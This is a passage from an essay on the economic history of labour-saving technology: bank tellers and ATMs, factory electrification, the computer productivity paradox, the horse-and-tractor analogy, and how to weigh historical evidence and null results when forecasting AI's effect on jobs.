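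Bessen (2015), in *Toil and Technology*, gives two reasons why ATMs did not reduce teller employment. First, ATMs made branches cheaper to run by cutting the number of tellers the average urban branch needed from 20 in 1988 to 13 in 2004. Banks opened more branches to compete for customers, and the number of urban branches rose by 43 percent. Second, the remaining work became more valuable, as tellers spent less time handling cash and more time getting to know customers and selling them financial services.

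Bessen's figures imply that new branches made up for fewer of the lost teller jobs than his conclusion suggests. If a bank cut its tellers per branch from 20 to 13 and opened 43 percent more branches, it would have about 93 percent of its former tellers (13/20 × 1.43). Keeping every job would have required 54 percent more branches. If both figures cover the same years, something other than new branches must explain part of the small national increase in tellers. Total American employment also grew by more than a quarter between 1985 and 2002, so tellers became a smaller share of the workforce even while their number was rising.

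The bigger weakness is that Bessen has no comparison group, so the national series can't show how many branches banks would have opened without cash machines. Richmond Fed (2025) describes nearly half a century of branch expansion before the recent decline, so the growth began before the machines arrived. States also relaxed their limits on branches from the 1970s, and Congress opened the way to interstate branching in 1994. Cheaper branches very likely helped, but the teller figures can't separate their effect from those of deregulation and a growing population. The telephone study allows that kind of separation because some cities switched and others did not.

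### Tellers since 2010

The number of bank branches peaked at more than 90,000 around 2010 and has since fallen by roughly 20,000, according to the Richmond Fed. Cash machines made branches cheaper to staff, but online and mobile banking gave customers less reason to visit them, for example by letting them deposit cheques by phone.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported 339,200 tellers in 2025 and expects 294,500 by 2035, a further fall of 13 percent (*Tellers*, updated August 2026). It attributes the decline to online and mobile banking and to newer machines that issue cards or let one teller serve several branches by video. So both the number of branches and the number of tellers in each are now falling.

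The Bureau of Labor Statistics underestimated how quickly teller jobs would disappear. It had projected that teller employment would fall by 8.3 percent, or 41,800 jobs, between 2016 and 2026. Those figures imply about 504,000 tellers in 2016, and about a third of those jobs were gone by 2025.

Whether cash machines look good or bad for tellers depends largely on which years are compared. The University of Michigan's Ford School reports just under 300,000 tellers in 1970 and about 600,000 by 2010.

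| Period | Tellers at the start | Tellers at the end | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–2010 | just under 300,000 | about 600,000 | roughly doubled |
| 1985–2002 | 500,000 | 527,000 | +5% |
| 2016–2025 | about 504,000 | 339,200 | −33% |
| 1985–2025 | 500,000 | 339,200 | −32% |
| 1970–2025 | just under 300,000 | 339,200 | about +13% |

The counts come from different sources and are not fully consistent. Kiernan, in *The Case of the Vanishing Teller*, puts the fall since 2010 at nearly 30 percent, which implies fewer than 500,000 tellers in that year instead of 600,000. But no plausible correction would reverse the recent decline. Brookings still observed in 2019 that branches and tellers had survived, and that there were slightly more branches in 2017 than in 2007, though comparing those two years misses the peak between them.

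Teller employment totals up to 2002 or 2010 gave no sign that the occupation was about to shrink. In *Vanguard Chief Economist*, an August 2026 Fortune commentary, Adam Schickling, chief economist at the fund manager Vanguard, described AI and jobs as "still in an ATM phase" (Schickling, 2026). If the parallel holds, stable employment in an occupation today is a poor guide to its prospects once a later product removes the customer's need for the service.

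The teller totals also do not show what happened to individual tellers. The expected decline averages about 4,500 jobs a year, while the bureau expects about 26,800 openings a year as tellers retire or change occupation, so banks could reduce the number of tellers just by hiring fewer of them. Kiernan finds that job postings for tellers fell by almost two-thirds between 2010 and 2024, a much steeper drop than in employment.

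People who do become tellers have few ways to advance. Kiernan reports that 64 percent of tellers are promoted within three years, but many only to senior teller, and just 4 percent reach better-paid occupations such as loan officer. Banks have created "relationship banker" and "universal banker" jobs that combine service with sales, much as Bessen described, but median pay in these jobs has fallen from nearly $70,000 in the early 2010s to about $52,000. These figures describe job advertisements and career histories, so they cannot show how much of the change is due to technology. They also don't show whether young people who would once have started as tellers found jobs as good. For telephone operators, the linked census records and city comparisons could at least begin to answer that question.

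## Electric motors and computers

Telephone switches and cash machines each changed one occupation. Electric motors and computers spread through most industries, as AI may, and American productivity grew slowly for decades after businesses began to install them. In a 1990 article, *The Dynamo and the Computer* (a dynamo is a machine that generates electricity), the economic historian Paul David argued that a general-purpose technology raises productivity only after a delay, because businesses first have to reorganize their work around it.

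### Factories built around a shaft

A typical factory of the 1880s took all its power from one steam engine or water wheel. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how the engine turned iron or steel shafts that hung from the ceiling along the length of each floor, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, regardless of the order of the work. Every shaft turned all day, even when few machines were running, and a breakdown could stop a room or the whole factory.

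Manufacturers probably first drove machinery with electricity in 1883. In the early years they mostly replaced the steam engine with a large motor and kept the shafts and belts. In the 1890s some adopted group drive, in which each motor turned a short shaft for one cluster of machines. A department could then run on its own, and factories typically burned 20 to 25 percent less coal. But fuel made up only about 0.5 to 3 percent of production costs, so the savings lowered total costs by at most about 0.75 percent.

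The larger gains came with unit drive, which put a separate motor on each machine. With no shafts overhead, a manufacturer could arrange machines in the order of the work, move one without stopping the others, and run cranes above the factory floor. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker summarised manufacturers' reports that electric driving had often raised output by 20 to 30 percent with the same floor space, machinery and workers. These reports came from enthusiasts, so the average factory probably gained less.

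Unit drive spread slowly, partly because each motor had to handle its own machine's heaviest load, which required five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute most of the delay to old shaft-driven factories that still worked, which owners had little reason to scrap. Electricity from regional utilities also did not become much cheaper until after about 1914.

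### The surge of the 1920s

The table combines Devine's figures for American manufacturing with David and Wright's estimate of the motors' share in 1919. All rows except the first are indexes, with 1879 set at 100.

| | 1899 | 1909 | 1919 | 1929 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electric motors' share of power for machinery | under 5% | 25% | just over 50% | 78% |
| Output | 270 | 426 | 598 | 980 |
| Hours worked | 184 | 256 | 320 | 305 |
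| Output per hour | 146 | 167 | 187 | 322 |
| Output per unit of capital | 70 | 59 | 49 | 75 |

Total factor productivity in manufacturing grew by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades, then by more than 5 percent a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups, so inventions in a few industries can't explain the change. Output per unit of capital, which had been falling since 1879, began to rise, as expected if better factory layouts were getting more out of the same buildings and equipment.

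Over the 1920s, manufacturing output rose 64 percent while hours worked fell about 5 percent. Hours fell because sales grew slightly more slowly than output per hour.

David and Wright credit rising wages as well as electricity. Mass immigration from Europe, which had brought more than a million people a year before 1914, stopped during the war, and Congress then restricted it. After 1920 the hourly wage of industrial workers was 50 to 70 percent higher, relative to prices, than it had been a decade earlier. The higher cost of labour gave employers a reason to reorganise, which they could do with electric power.

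Damron (2025), in *Gains from Factory Electrification*, tests the effect on individual factories, using reports that North Carolina collected from 714 cotton mills between 1905 and 1926. The share of mills using electricity rose from 5 to 83 percent. Well-managed mills may have been both more productive and quicker to electrify, so Damron, like Feigenbaum and Gross, compares changes at mills that electrified with changes at mills that did not. Electrifying raised total factor productivity by 9 percent and output per worker by 10 percent. Mills running entirely on electricity also had a much larger advantage in output per worker than those that kept some steam or water power, which fits David's argument. This evidence is weaker because it compares different mills, not changes within the same mills.

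A gain of 9 percent is small next to the 76 percent rise in manufacturing's total factor productivity during the 1920s. Damron's method follows existing mills, which could not easily rebuild, and it leaves out anything that raised productivity at every mill at once. Damron notes that growth-accounting studies attribute a quarter to a half of manufacturing's total factor productivity growth in that decade to electrification, which leaves at least half to other causes.

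Workers shared the gains unevenly. In the mills that electrified, the highest daily wage rose by about 4.5 percent for men and 3.5 percent for women, while the lowest wages did not change. The mills did not take on significantly more people. Damron suspects that better layouts reduced the need for unskilled workers to carry materials, which accounted for over 20 percent of the average factory's wage bill by one contemporary estimate. In other North Carolina industries, electrified factories paid about 16 percent more on average but produced over 30 percent more per worker, so labour received a smaller share of output. When Damron follows the same factories from 1915 to 1920, these differences shrink, and the fall in labour's share is no longer statistically clear.

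### Solow's remark

By the 1980s American offices were filling with computers while productivity stagnated. In July 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Many writers attribute the line to the *New York Review of Books*, but Stand-Up Economist's *Solow's computer age quote* traced it to the *New York Times Book Review*.

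*Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000) reports that growth in American total factor productivity slowed from about 1.4 percent a year between 1890 and 1966 to 0.04 percent a year between 1966 and 1989. *The Solow Productivity Paradox* (Triplett, 1999) lists seven explanations, including that computers are less productive than people think. Most of the debate was about how few computers there were, how badly statisticians measured output, and how long a new technology takes to raise productivity.

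People saw computers everywhere, but they were a small part of the economy. Daniel Sichel estimated that from 1987 to 1993 computer hardware grew by about 17 percent a year and accounted for 0.9 percent of national income, while software grew by about 15 percent a year and accounted for 0.7 percent. Multiplying each growth rate by its income share gives a combined contribution to output growth of about 0.26 percentage points a year (0.17 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.7). This small contribution explains why computers did not produce a boom, but it doesn't explain why total factor productivity growth fell almost to zero, and David thinks it doesn't address the main mystery.

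Mismeasurement was a plausible explanation for the slowdown because statisticians who overstate price rises, for example by missing improvements in quality, understate productivity. A government commission concluded in the mid-1990s that the consumer price index overstated inflation by 1.1 points a year. To correct for such errors, David adds between 0.6 and 1.1 points to productivity growth for 1966 to 1989, which raises it to between 0.64 and 1.14 percent, still well below the earlier 1.4 percent. The correction also assumes that the error began in 1966, which nobody had shown. Zvi Griliches calculated that the shift towards services, whose output is hard to measure, explained less than 12 percent of the slowdown in labour productivity.

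David favoured delay as the explanation, though he thought the others each held some truth. Computer equipment supplied 0.56 percent of the services of all business equipment in 1979 and 13.8 percent in 1990, so computing in the late 1980s had spread about as far as electric motors had by 1900. Firms tended to add personal computers to their existing mainframes without changing how people worked, much as factories had added motors to their existing shafts. David showed that a cost-saving technology has its largest effect on productivity growth only after it passes the halfway point of its spread, which electric motors reached around 1919.

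Triplett objected that computer prices had fallen much faster than electricity prices ever did, so the timetable for electricity was no guide. David answered that the price of computer services, including software, had fallen 7.9 percent a year from 1987 to 1993, while the price of electricity had fallen 10 percent a year from 1912 to 1920. He conceded that the similarity might be coincidence and warned against using the past to predict when, or whether, a productivity surge would come.

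### The boom and the slowdown after it

American labour productivity growth did pick up, to nearly 3 percent a year from 1995 to 2004, according to the University of Chicago economist Chad Syverson, writing in 2026 for the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington think tank. Growth then fell to about 1.5 percent a year in the 2010s.

The computer boom weakened the case that computers were useless, and it roughly fit the explanation that their benefits were delayed. But it was much shorter than the electric boom. David and Wright date a high-growth era from the 1920s to the 1970s, whereas the computer boom lasted about nine years, even though businesses kept buying computers and connecting them to the internet. Either computers had less to offer than electricity, or their main benefits were missing from the statistics.

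The boom was hard to recognise while it was happening. In January 2000, about halfway through it, David reported that even optimistic academic economists were waiting to see whether the improvement would last.

### The productivity J-curve

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Syverson have a theory of why measured productivity can fall before it rises. To use a new technology well, a firm must train people and redesign its work. Accountants record the wages for doing this as a cost but don't count the redesign as output, though they would count a new building. Productivity therefore looks lower than it is during the investment. Later the redesigned process helps produce goods but isn't counted among the firm's inputs, so productivity growth looks faster than it is.

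Suppose a firm has 100 workers who make 100 units of goods a year. For two years it assigns 10 of them to redesign its work, and the other 90 make 90 units a year. In the third year all 100 make goods again and produce 115 units. Assume the redesign is worth what the 10 workers would otherwise have made.

| Year | Goods | Redesign work (not counted) | Measured output per worker | Output per worker, counting the redesign |
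|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 90 | 10 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 90 | 10 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 115 | 0 | 1.15 | 1.15 |

Measured productivity drops by 10 percent, then jumps by 28 percent between years 2 and 3. If the redesign is counted as output, productivity never drops, and it rises by 15 percent. Total factor productivity rises by less than that, because the firm now has an asset that cost 20 units. If ordinary equipment costing 20 units would have earned 4 units a year, then 4 of the 15 extra units are a normal return on investment, and total factor productivity has risen by about 11 percent.

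Measured productivity dips and then climbs in a rough J shape. Syverson reports that for earlier technologies the dip may have lasted well over a decade, with a cumulative measurement error of more than 10 percent.

A failed redesign looks the same at first. If output in the example returned to 100 in year 3, the figures for years 1 and 2 would not change. David gave a related warning that firms could sink resources into "blind alleys". Weak productivity while a technology spreads is therefore compatible with a later boom but isn't evidence for one.

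Most of the gains from electrifying factories arrived late and at about the same time, though group drive brought modest savings along the way. A reader's comment beneath Syverson's essay overstates this pattern in making a different objection, that factories gained nothing from unit drive until they scrapped the old power system, so the gains followed a threshold rather than a smooth curve. Generative AI has come into wide use within about four years, compared with three decades for electric motors in factories, but using a tool widely requires far less change than rebuilding an office around it.

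### The jobs computers took and the new job titles

In the standard account of computers and work, published in 2003, David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane argued that computers replace people in tasks that follow explicit rules, such as calculating a payroll, filing records or repeating the same step on an assembly line. Computers also make other people more productive, particularly those who solve unfamiliar problems or deal with complicated human situations. Routine clerical and production work shrank, especially in the industries that computerised fastest. Generative AI does not fit this division neatly, because it can draft a report or write a program without anyone spelling out the rules.

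The growth of new kinds of work is harder to measure. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Autor and colleagues that compared eight decades of census job titles. It found that about 60 percent of American employment in 2018 was in job titles that did not exist in 1940, and that the share among professionals was 74 percent. Esposito and Zhang both work at micro1, which sells expert human work to AI laboratories, so they have a commercial interest in how people see AI's effect on jobs.

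The 60 percent figure covers 78 years and every cause of change, including war, medicine and rising incomes. Some new titles may also be new names for old work. Figures for shorter periods vary widely with the method. In Autor and colleagues' data, 11.4 percent of labour in 2000 was in titles added during the 1990s, but Jeffrey Lin, using a different catalogue of titles for each decade, found 4.4 percent in new work that year. In Autor and colleagues' data, titles added between 2000 and 2018 accounted for 9.9 percent of labour in 2018, so new work arrived more slowly after 2000 than in the 1990s.

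### New firms and old firms, 1978 to 1998

Esposito and Zhang argue that job losses appear before job creation because established firms can cut staff quickly, while new products and firms take years to grow. For the computer era, they use census records that sort American employers by age. Firms that first hired workers in 1978 or later employed 2.55 million people in 1978 and 45.68 million in 1998, or 42.4 percent of payroll jobs. Employment at older firms fell by 5.69 million. The new jobs were fairly durable, since each year's group of new firms kept about 80 percent of its initial employment after five years.

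Much of that pattern follows from how the groups are defined. The later group starts with one year's new firms and gains more every year, whereas the older group can only lose members. A bakery that opened in 1985 counts towards the 42 percent as much as a software company does. The records also lack a comparison period without computers, so the share does not measure how many of those jobs computing created.

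Their comparison of 84 industries addresses the question more directly. They measure each industry's exposure to automation by combining its 1980 mix of occupations with patents from the 1980s, then test whether employment changed differently in more exposed industries. The table shows the difference for an industry one standard deviation more exposed than average, in percentage points of its 1978 employment. Standard errors are in brackets.

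| | By 1982 | By 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms operating before 1977 | −4.95 (1.84) | −9.39 (6.57) |
| Firms entering in 1977 or later | +0.82 (1.28) | +5.94 (7.17) |

The early losses at older firms are statistically clear, but the later gains at new firms are uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval running from a loss of about 8 points to a gain of about 20. Esposito and Zhang call the later build-up "suggestive rather than precise". If the estimates are taken at face value, new firms would have made up about 63 percent of the older firms' shortfall after two decades, leaving the more exposed industries about 3.5 points behind.

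Two other details weaken the link to computers. The economy was in a deep recession in 1982, which may have hurt the exposed industries more, although Esposito and Zhang compare industries within the same broad sector. When they replace the patent measure with the amount of routine mental work in each industry, which Autor, Levy and Murnane expected computers to take over, the differences become small and imprecise for both old and new firms.

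Their model suggests why the speed of adoption might matter. It assumes that existing firms take time to expand sales after their costs fall, and that new products take time to reach the market. A sudden gain in AI's efficiency cuts paid hours by 4.6 percent at once. If the same gain is spread over seven years, hours fall by about a quarter of a percent and recover after about seven years. Hours across the economy would not fall at all if firms could expand instantly, so the size of the loss depends heavily on how slowly firms are assumed to grow.

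## What history can prove, and who bears the burden of proof

Machines took work from spinners, weavers, telephone operators, bank tellers and factory hands, yet none of those losses left a large part of the population permanently without jobs. Many economists treat that record as a reason to expect the same from AI. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Each major wave of labour-saving technology since the 1770s prompted predictions of lasting mass unemployment.
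2. None of those predictions came true for long.
3. AI resembles the earlier technologies in whatever kept people employed.
4. So AI will probably not cause lasting mass unemployment, and anyone who expects it to must show what is different.

Optimists often assume, without saying so, that AI resembles earlier technologies, though most of the serious disagreement is about whether it does. The economics blog Conversable Economist (2019) presents the rest of the optimists' case as a dialogue between a worried person and a sceptic. The sceptic grants that this time may be different, since nobody can prove that the future will match the past, but says that evidence of permanent job loss for the whole population is "nonexistent".

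### Alarms that failed

On 22 March 1964 the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964), whose members included the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal, sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum on automation. The committee argued that "cybernation", the combination of computers and self-regulating machines, would yield almost unlimited output with less and less labour. Unemployment had stayed at or above 5.5 percent throughout the decade. By the committee's count, private industry's own efforts accounted for only about 200,000 of the 4.3 million jobs added between 1957 and 1962. The committee expected private employers to create no significant number of jobs in the coming years if automation reached services. The worry was mainstream. Johnson (1964) had proposed a national commission on automation thirteen days earlier in *Letter to the President of the Senate and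 to the Speaker*.

Unemployment then fell to 3.5 percent by 1969. That doesn't refute everything in the memorandum, because the committee had also argued that military spending was propping up employment, and the Vietnam War increased that spending. The sociologist Daniel Bell later gave a simpler explanation for the failure, that the promised leap in productivity never came. If he was right, we can learn little from the episode about how workers would have fared if the machines had arrived.

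In *The End of Work* (1995), Rifkin predicted a "steady and inevitable decline of jobs" as computers and robots spread through nearly every industry. In a 1995 *New York Times* article that Elon University reproduces, he accepted that technology had created more jobs than it destroyed since the Industrial Revolution, but argued that this would not happen again. According to *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth* (Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth, 2015), he also cited with approval a union leader who expected that within thirty years 2 percent of the world's labour force could produce all the goods people needed. In 2025, thirty years later, 62.6 percent of American adults were still working or looking for work. This failure counts for more than the committee's because computers did spread after 1995 and productivity growth did pick up.

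Warnings that technology will destroy jobs also tend to come when the economy is weak. Mokyr and colleagues describe the labour economist Ewan Clague expecting in 1935 that industry would displace workers faster than it could reabsorb them. The Nobel laureate Wassily Leontief published a similar warning in September 1982, as American unemployment passed 10 percent. Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2016) notes that unemployment fell to 5.5 percent or lower several times afterwards, but that Leontief's other worry, about who would receive the gains, proved better founded, since incomes became more unequal. When a slump prompts the warning, the recovery that follows is weak evidence about whether technology destroys jobs.

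### How much a few waves can show

Suppose somebody knows only that five waves (textile machinery, steam, electricity, the internal combustion engine and computers) passed without lasting mass unemployment. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance that an event happens next time as

(times it has happened + 1) / (trials + 2)

With no occurrences in five trials, the chance is 1/7, or about 14 percent. If each of the 25 decades since 1770 counts as a trial, the chance is 1/27, or about 4 percent. Both calculations use the same history, so the estimate depends heavily on how one divides that history into trials.

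Either way, the rule assumes independent trials, and the waves were not independent. Farm workers displaced by tractors took jobs in factories that electric power had helped to expand, and many young women who could no longer become telephone operators became typists, a job that computers later reduced. Workers displaced by one wave could find jobs created by another partly because the machines of the day left so much for people to do. The record is therefore closer to one long run of luck or good fit than to five separate tests.

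Much also depends on what counts as "for long". Mokyr and colleagues are optimists about AI, yet they acknowledge that by many estimates British wages took longer than an average working lifetime to reflect the productivity gains of the Industrial Revolution, a delay Allen called Engels' pause. They describe the ruin of the cottage trades as "by and large a one-generation affair", but that generation still bore the losses. They also concluded that technological unemployment had not occurred on a large scale in that period, though Schneider's later evidence on hand spinners is hard to reconcile with that. The historical record supports the claim that mass unemployment was not permanent, but not the claim that displaced workers ended up all right.

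People also stayed employed because they took on new tasks. In the 1890s an American government study compared hand production with machine production task by task. Jeremy Atack, Robert Margo and Paul Rhode found that new tasks took up a share of time in machine production five times larger than the share abandoned tasks had taken up in hand production, according to Conversable Economist's summary of their analysis. The new tasks included maintaining steam engines, supervising workers and packing goods for distant markets. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that this source of work had weakened before generative AI appeared.

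### Horses and tractors

The best-known argument that AI could break the pattern compares workers with horses. Leontief (1979), in *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?*, pointed out that output per horse rose as farmers switched to tractors. If a hypothetical district harvests 1,000 tons a year and cuts its horses from 100 to 10, the harvest per horse rises from 10 tons to 100, even though the horses work no harder. Output per hour rose the same way at the supermarket that replaced cashiers with kiosks. Leontief (1983), in *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment*, predicted that people's role in production would shrink as horses' role had.

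For a long time, the argument from history worked for horses too. *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, an online essay, describes how horses stayed central to the English and then the American economy for about 600 years before 1900. After the railway opened between Liverpool and Manchester, the number of daily coaches between the two cities fell from 29 in early 1830 to one by 1833. But passengers and freight still had to get to and from the stations, and the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. A forecaster who applied Laplace's rule to those 60 decades would have put the chance of a collapse in the next one at 1 in 62. The American horse population peaked around 1915, and by 1960 it had fallen by 85 percent. Steam engines had replaced horses in some tasks and made them more useful in others, but the combustion engine eventually did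 nearly all their tasks.

For about a generation the switch looked incomplete. As late as 1940, most American farms had horses or mules and no tractor.

Susskind (2026), in *A World Without Work*, a lecture at Gresham College in London, argues more generally that machines substitute for people in some tasks and complement them in others. Earlier alarmists were wrong, he says, because they underestimated how much machines complement people. Susskind thinks AI could weaken this effect, because machines may also take over the tasks that become more valuable. He distinguishes frictional technological unemployment, in which jobs exist but displaced workers lack the skills or live in the wrong place, from structural technological unemployment, in which there are too few jobs. Hand spinners mostly suffered the frictional kind. Susskind calls the structural kind possible but not inevitable.

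Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, puts the idea into production functions, which relate an economy's output Y to its technology A and its inputs:

- Farming economies: Y = A·F(T, L), where T is land and L is labour. Land was scarce and population grew until most people earned just enough to survive.
- Industrial economies: Y = A·F(K, L), where K is capital. Firms could keep building more capital, so labour became the scarce input, and output and average wages in rich countries rose about twentyfold.
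- An economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at all intellectual work: Y = A·F(K, L + M), where M is computing power and robots.

The plus sign in the last function makes a machine a perfect substitute for a worker. An employer will then pay a person no more than a machine would cost to do the same work, and that cost falls as companies build more machines. Korinek assumes, without trying to prove it, that machines can do everything, including physical work, and the result follows directly from that assumption. If people keep even a few essential tasks that machines cannot do, labour can remain scarce and wages can rise.

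Korinek's paper with Donghyun Suh, *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), shows why present wages may be a poor guide to future ones. In one scenario, wages surge as machines take over more work, because human labor becomes the bottleneck in the remaining tasks, and then collapse before full AGI arrives. Early in that scenario, workers would see evidence much like what optimists cite.

### Reasons people may keep their jobs

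Mokyr and colleagues reply that fundamental economic principles will still hold. They call it "nonsensical" to suppose that machines could have a comparative advantage in every activity. Comparative advantage means being better at something relative to the other things one could do, so by definition nobody can have it in everything. People should therefore always have some task worth leaving to them.

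The essay on horses tests this reply with an example.

| A day's work | Horse | Tractor |
|---|---|---|
| Ploughing | 1 acre | 5 acres |
| Hauling | 5 ton-miles | 50 ton-miles |

The tractor is better than the horse at both ploughing and hauling, but the horse has a comparative advantage in ploughing, since it gives up 5 ton-miles of hauling to plough an acre and the tractor gives up 10. Suppose a farmer has one of each and three acres to plough in a day. If the horse ploughs one acre, the tractor can plough the other two in 0.4 of a day and then haul 30 ton-miles. Without the horse, the tractor needs 0.6 of a day to plough and can haul only 20. The horse therefore adds 10 ton-miles a day. If hauling pays 10 cents a ton-mile, the horse's work is worth $1 a day, and if its feed and stabling cost $1.50, the farmer sells it.

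So comparative advantage guarantees people something useful to do but not a wage they can live on. One response is that AI would also make living cheaper. The price of hay fell by half between 1910 and 1930, which slowed the horses' decline but didn't stop it, perhaps because shelter and care did not also get cheaper. In the discussion beneath the essay, its author sketches a model in which wages hold steady only if tools that help people improve at least a third as fast as full automation does. If robots get 9 percent better each year, for example, the tools must get 3 percent better. That condition is demanding but possible to meet, and governments and companies could influence it by what they choose to develop.

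Scarce computing power protects people more, at least for a while. When firms compete for chips, they use AI where it is worth most and leave other work to people. In the model by Esposito and Zhang, a firm automates a task only if computing plus human checking costs less than having a person do it, so more tasks stay with people when computing is expensive. But companies can build more data centres, and American private investment in AI rose from $109 billion in 2024 to $286 billion in 2025. Scarcity seems more likely to delay the outcome Korinek describes than to prevent it.

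Demand for human service could last longer. The jobs that remain for horses, such as racing and pony rides, mostly require an actual horse, and many people may prefer a human nurse, teacher or musician however good the machine is. Equitable Growth's *Technological Progress Anxiety*, a reply to Mokyr and colleagues, suggests that once machines substitute for brains as well as muscles, people will be left with only their smiles and whatever brainwork computers cannot yet do. Demand for human workers would then depend mainly on how much customers would pay for human service. The bank tellers are a discouraging example, since many customers stopped visiting branches once they could deposit cheques by phone.

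People also differ from horses in that they can own machines and vote. Leontief made this point himself, and wanted shorter working weeks and income support for workers. He gave the example of an Iowa farm family that worked far less than its grandparents and lived better because it owned the machinery. Conversable Economist objects that most of that family's neighbours had left farming altogether. A society could use ownership and votes to distribute the income from machines so that everyone prospered, even while employment fell.

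The last reply is that deployment takes time. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in 2025 that AI will affect the economy over decades, because organisations can change only so fast and need to learn what they can trust the systems to do. The history of electric motors supports their argument. AI use is spreading faster than this might suggest. By the second quarter of 2026, 45 percent of employed American adults used generative AI for their jobs, a share that personal computers took sixteen years to reach. But wide use does not mean that organisations have already reorganised their work, and only reorganisation is likely to eliminate many jobs. Slow deployment gives workers time to adjust but does not change where the economy ends up.

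### Default, standard of proof and cost of error

"Who bears the burden of proof?" combines three questions that people can answer separately: what to believe before new evidence comes in (the default), how much evidence it should take to abandon that belief (the standard of proof), and how bad it would be to act on the wrong belief (the stakes). High stakes can justify preparing for something that one thinks unlikely.

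Juvonen, in *Argument framing with "This time is different"*, a personal blog post, observes that either side can choose a default that makes the other's claim look extraordinary. Permanent job loss would be an exception to two centuries of human employment, but if the comparison is with horses, mules and messenger pigeons, which all lost their jobs to technology, the exception would be people keeping theirs. Juvonen concludes that the phrase "this time is different" deserves little weight, which seems right. The human record is still the better comparison, because human workers learned new tasks in every earlier wave and horses never did. It is therefore a reasonable starting point for estimating the chance of lasting net job loss, and it justifies a low but not negligible probability.

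The consequences of error matter more for policy. Suppose that lasting net job loss would cost families $300 billion, and that a $10 billion programme set up in advance would prevent half of that harm. The programme is worth its price if the chance of job loss exceeds 10/150, or 6.7 percent. A government could therefore be right to fund it even while thinking such job loss very unlikely. A tax that slowed AI adoption everywhere would need much stronger evidence, because the public would lose the benefits of faster adoption if the fear of job loss proved wrong.

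Anyone who uses history to dismiss fears about jobs should apply it to promises of a productivity boom too. Electricity and computers took decades to raise national productivity growth, so a forecast that AI will do it within a few years needs its own evidence. Studies of individual tasks are not enough to support that forecast. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts typical gains at 20 to 60 percent in controlled studies and 15 to 30 percent in most workplace experiments, but national productivity also depends on how much of the economy's work those tasks make up and on what firms do with the time saved. Several years of faster growth in total factor productivity would be a fair standard, though it would mean recognising a real boom late, as happened in the 1990s. That delay does less harm than a government committing itself to spending revenue that never arrives.

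The record of earlier technology booms supports a default assumption that AI will not cause lasting net job loss across the economy. But some groups of workers lost income or work for years in nearly every boom, so anyone who says AI will not harm any group this way has to explain what has changed.

Dario Amodei's forecast of May 2025 makes both kinds of claim. He said AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) cites a CNBC report that he warned again in January 2026 of "unusually painful" disruption. There is precedent for deep losses in one kind of job, since a switch to dial telephones cut the number of young operators in a city by at least half, but not for losses on that scale across most office occupations within five years. American unemployment has also rarely reached 10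 percent outside severe recessions. So Amodei bears the burden of proof on both the breadth and the speed of the losses. His five years end in May 2030, so the absence of mass unemployment by late 2026 does not refute him. Because he said "could", even the outcome in 2030 may not settle whether he was wrong, whereas a stated probability would have let others score the forecast.

History supports a clear presumption of net benefit only over the long run. Later generations gained enormously from mechanised textiles and electric power, but many workers who lived through the change did not. Better data could measure each group's gains and losses but, as with the scenarios by Korinek and colleagues, could not settle how to weigh them.

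### How much a null result should change

A null result is a finding of no statistically clear effect. How much it should reassure people depends on how likely it would be if the feared outcome were coming.

Suppose someone gives lasting net job loss from AI a 10 percent chance, between the 4 and 14 percent that Laplace's rule produced. A study then finds no clear effect on employment so far. Suppose there was a 70 percent chance of that finding if lasting job loss is coming, because the early losses would be small, and a 95 percent chance if it is not. By Bayes' rule, the new probability is

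(0.10 × 0.70) / (0.10 × 0.70 + 0.90 × 0.95) = 0.070 / 0.925 = 7.6 percent

The result is only slightly reassuring. Someone who began at 50 percent would fall to about 42 percent. In the $10 billion programme example, 7.6 percent is still above the 6.7 percent threshold, so the government should still pay for it.

Finding a clear job loss would change the probability of lasting job loss much more than a null result would. Under the same assumptions, a study would find a clear loss 30 percent of the time if lasting job loss were coming and 5 percent of the time otherwise, so finding one would raise the probability from 10 to 40 percent. A null result is still strong evidence against sudden losses. If it would have only a 10 percent chance if losses were going to be sudden, a 10 percent prior for sudden losses would fall to about 1 percent.

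All these inputs are invented, and the result depends mostly on the 70 percent. Esposito and Zhang's simulation, in which firms cut labour faster than they expand, offers some support for a high figure. It assumes that computing for AI becomes 50 percent more efficient and that starting a new product takes entrepreneurs 25 percent less effort.

| | Gain arrives at once | Gain spreads over seven years |
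|---|---|---|
| Largest fall in paid hours | 4.6% | 0.23% |
| When hours are lowest | immediately | about year 4 |
| When hours recover | about year 3 | about year 7 |
| Fall in real wages | 9.2% at first | 0.1% at most |
| Hours after 15 years | 0.32% higher | 0.32% higher |

A fall of 0.23 percent is far too small to stand out in national payroll figures. Esposito and Zhang found that American industries more exposed to AI had no clearly larger job losses up to the first quarter of 2026. They acknowledge that this fits both the gradual version of their model and AI having no effect on payrolls, but they think the data rule out a sudden gain of this size.

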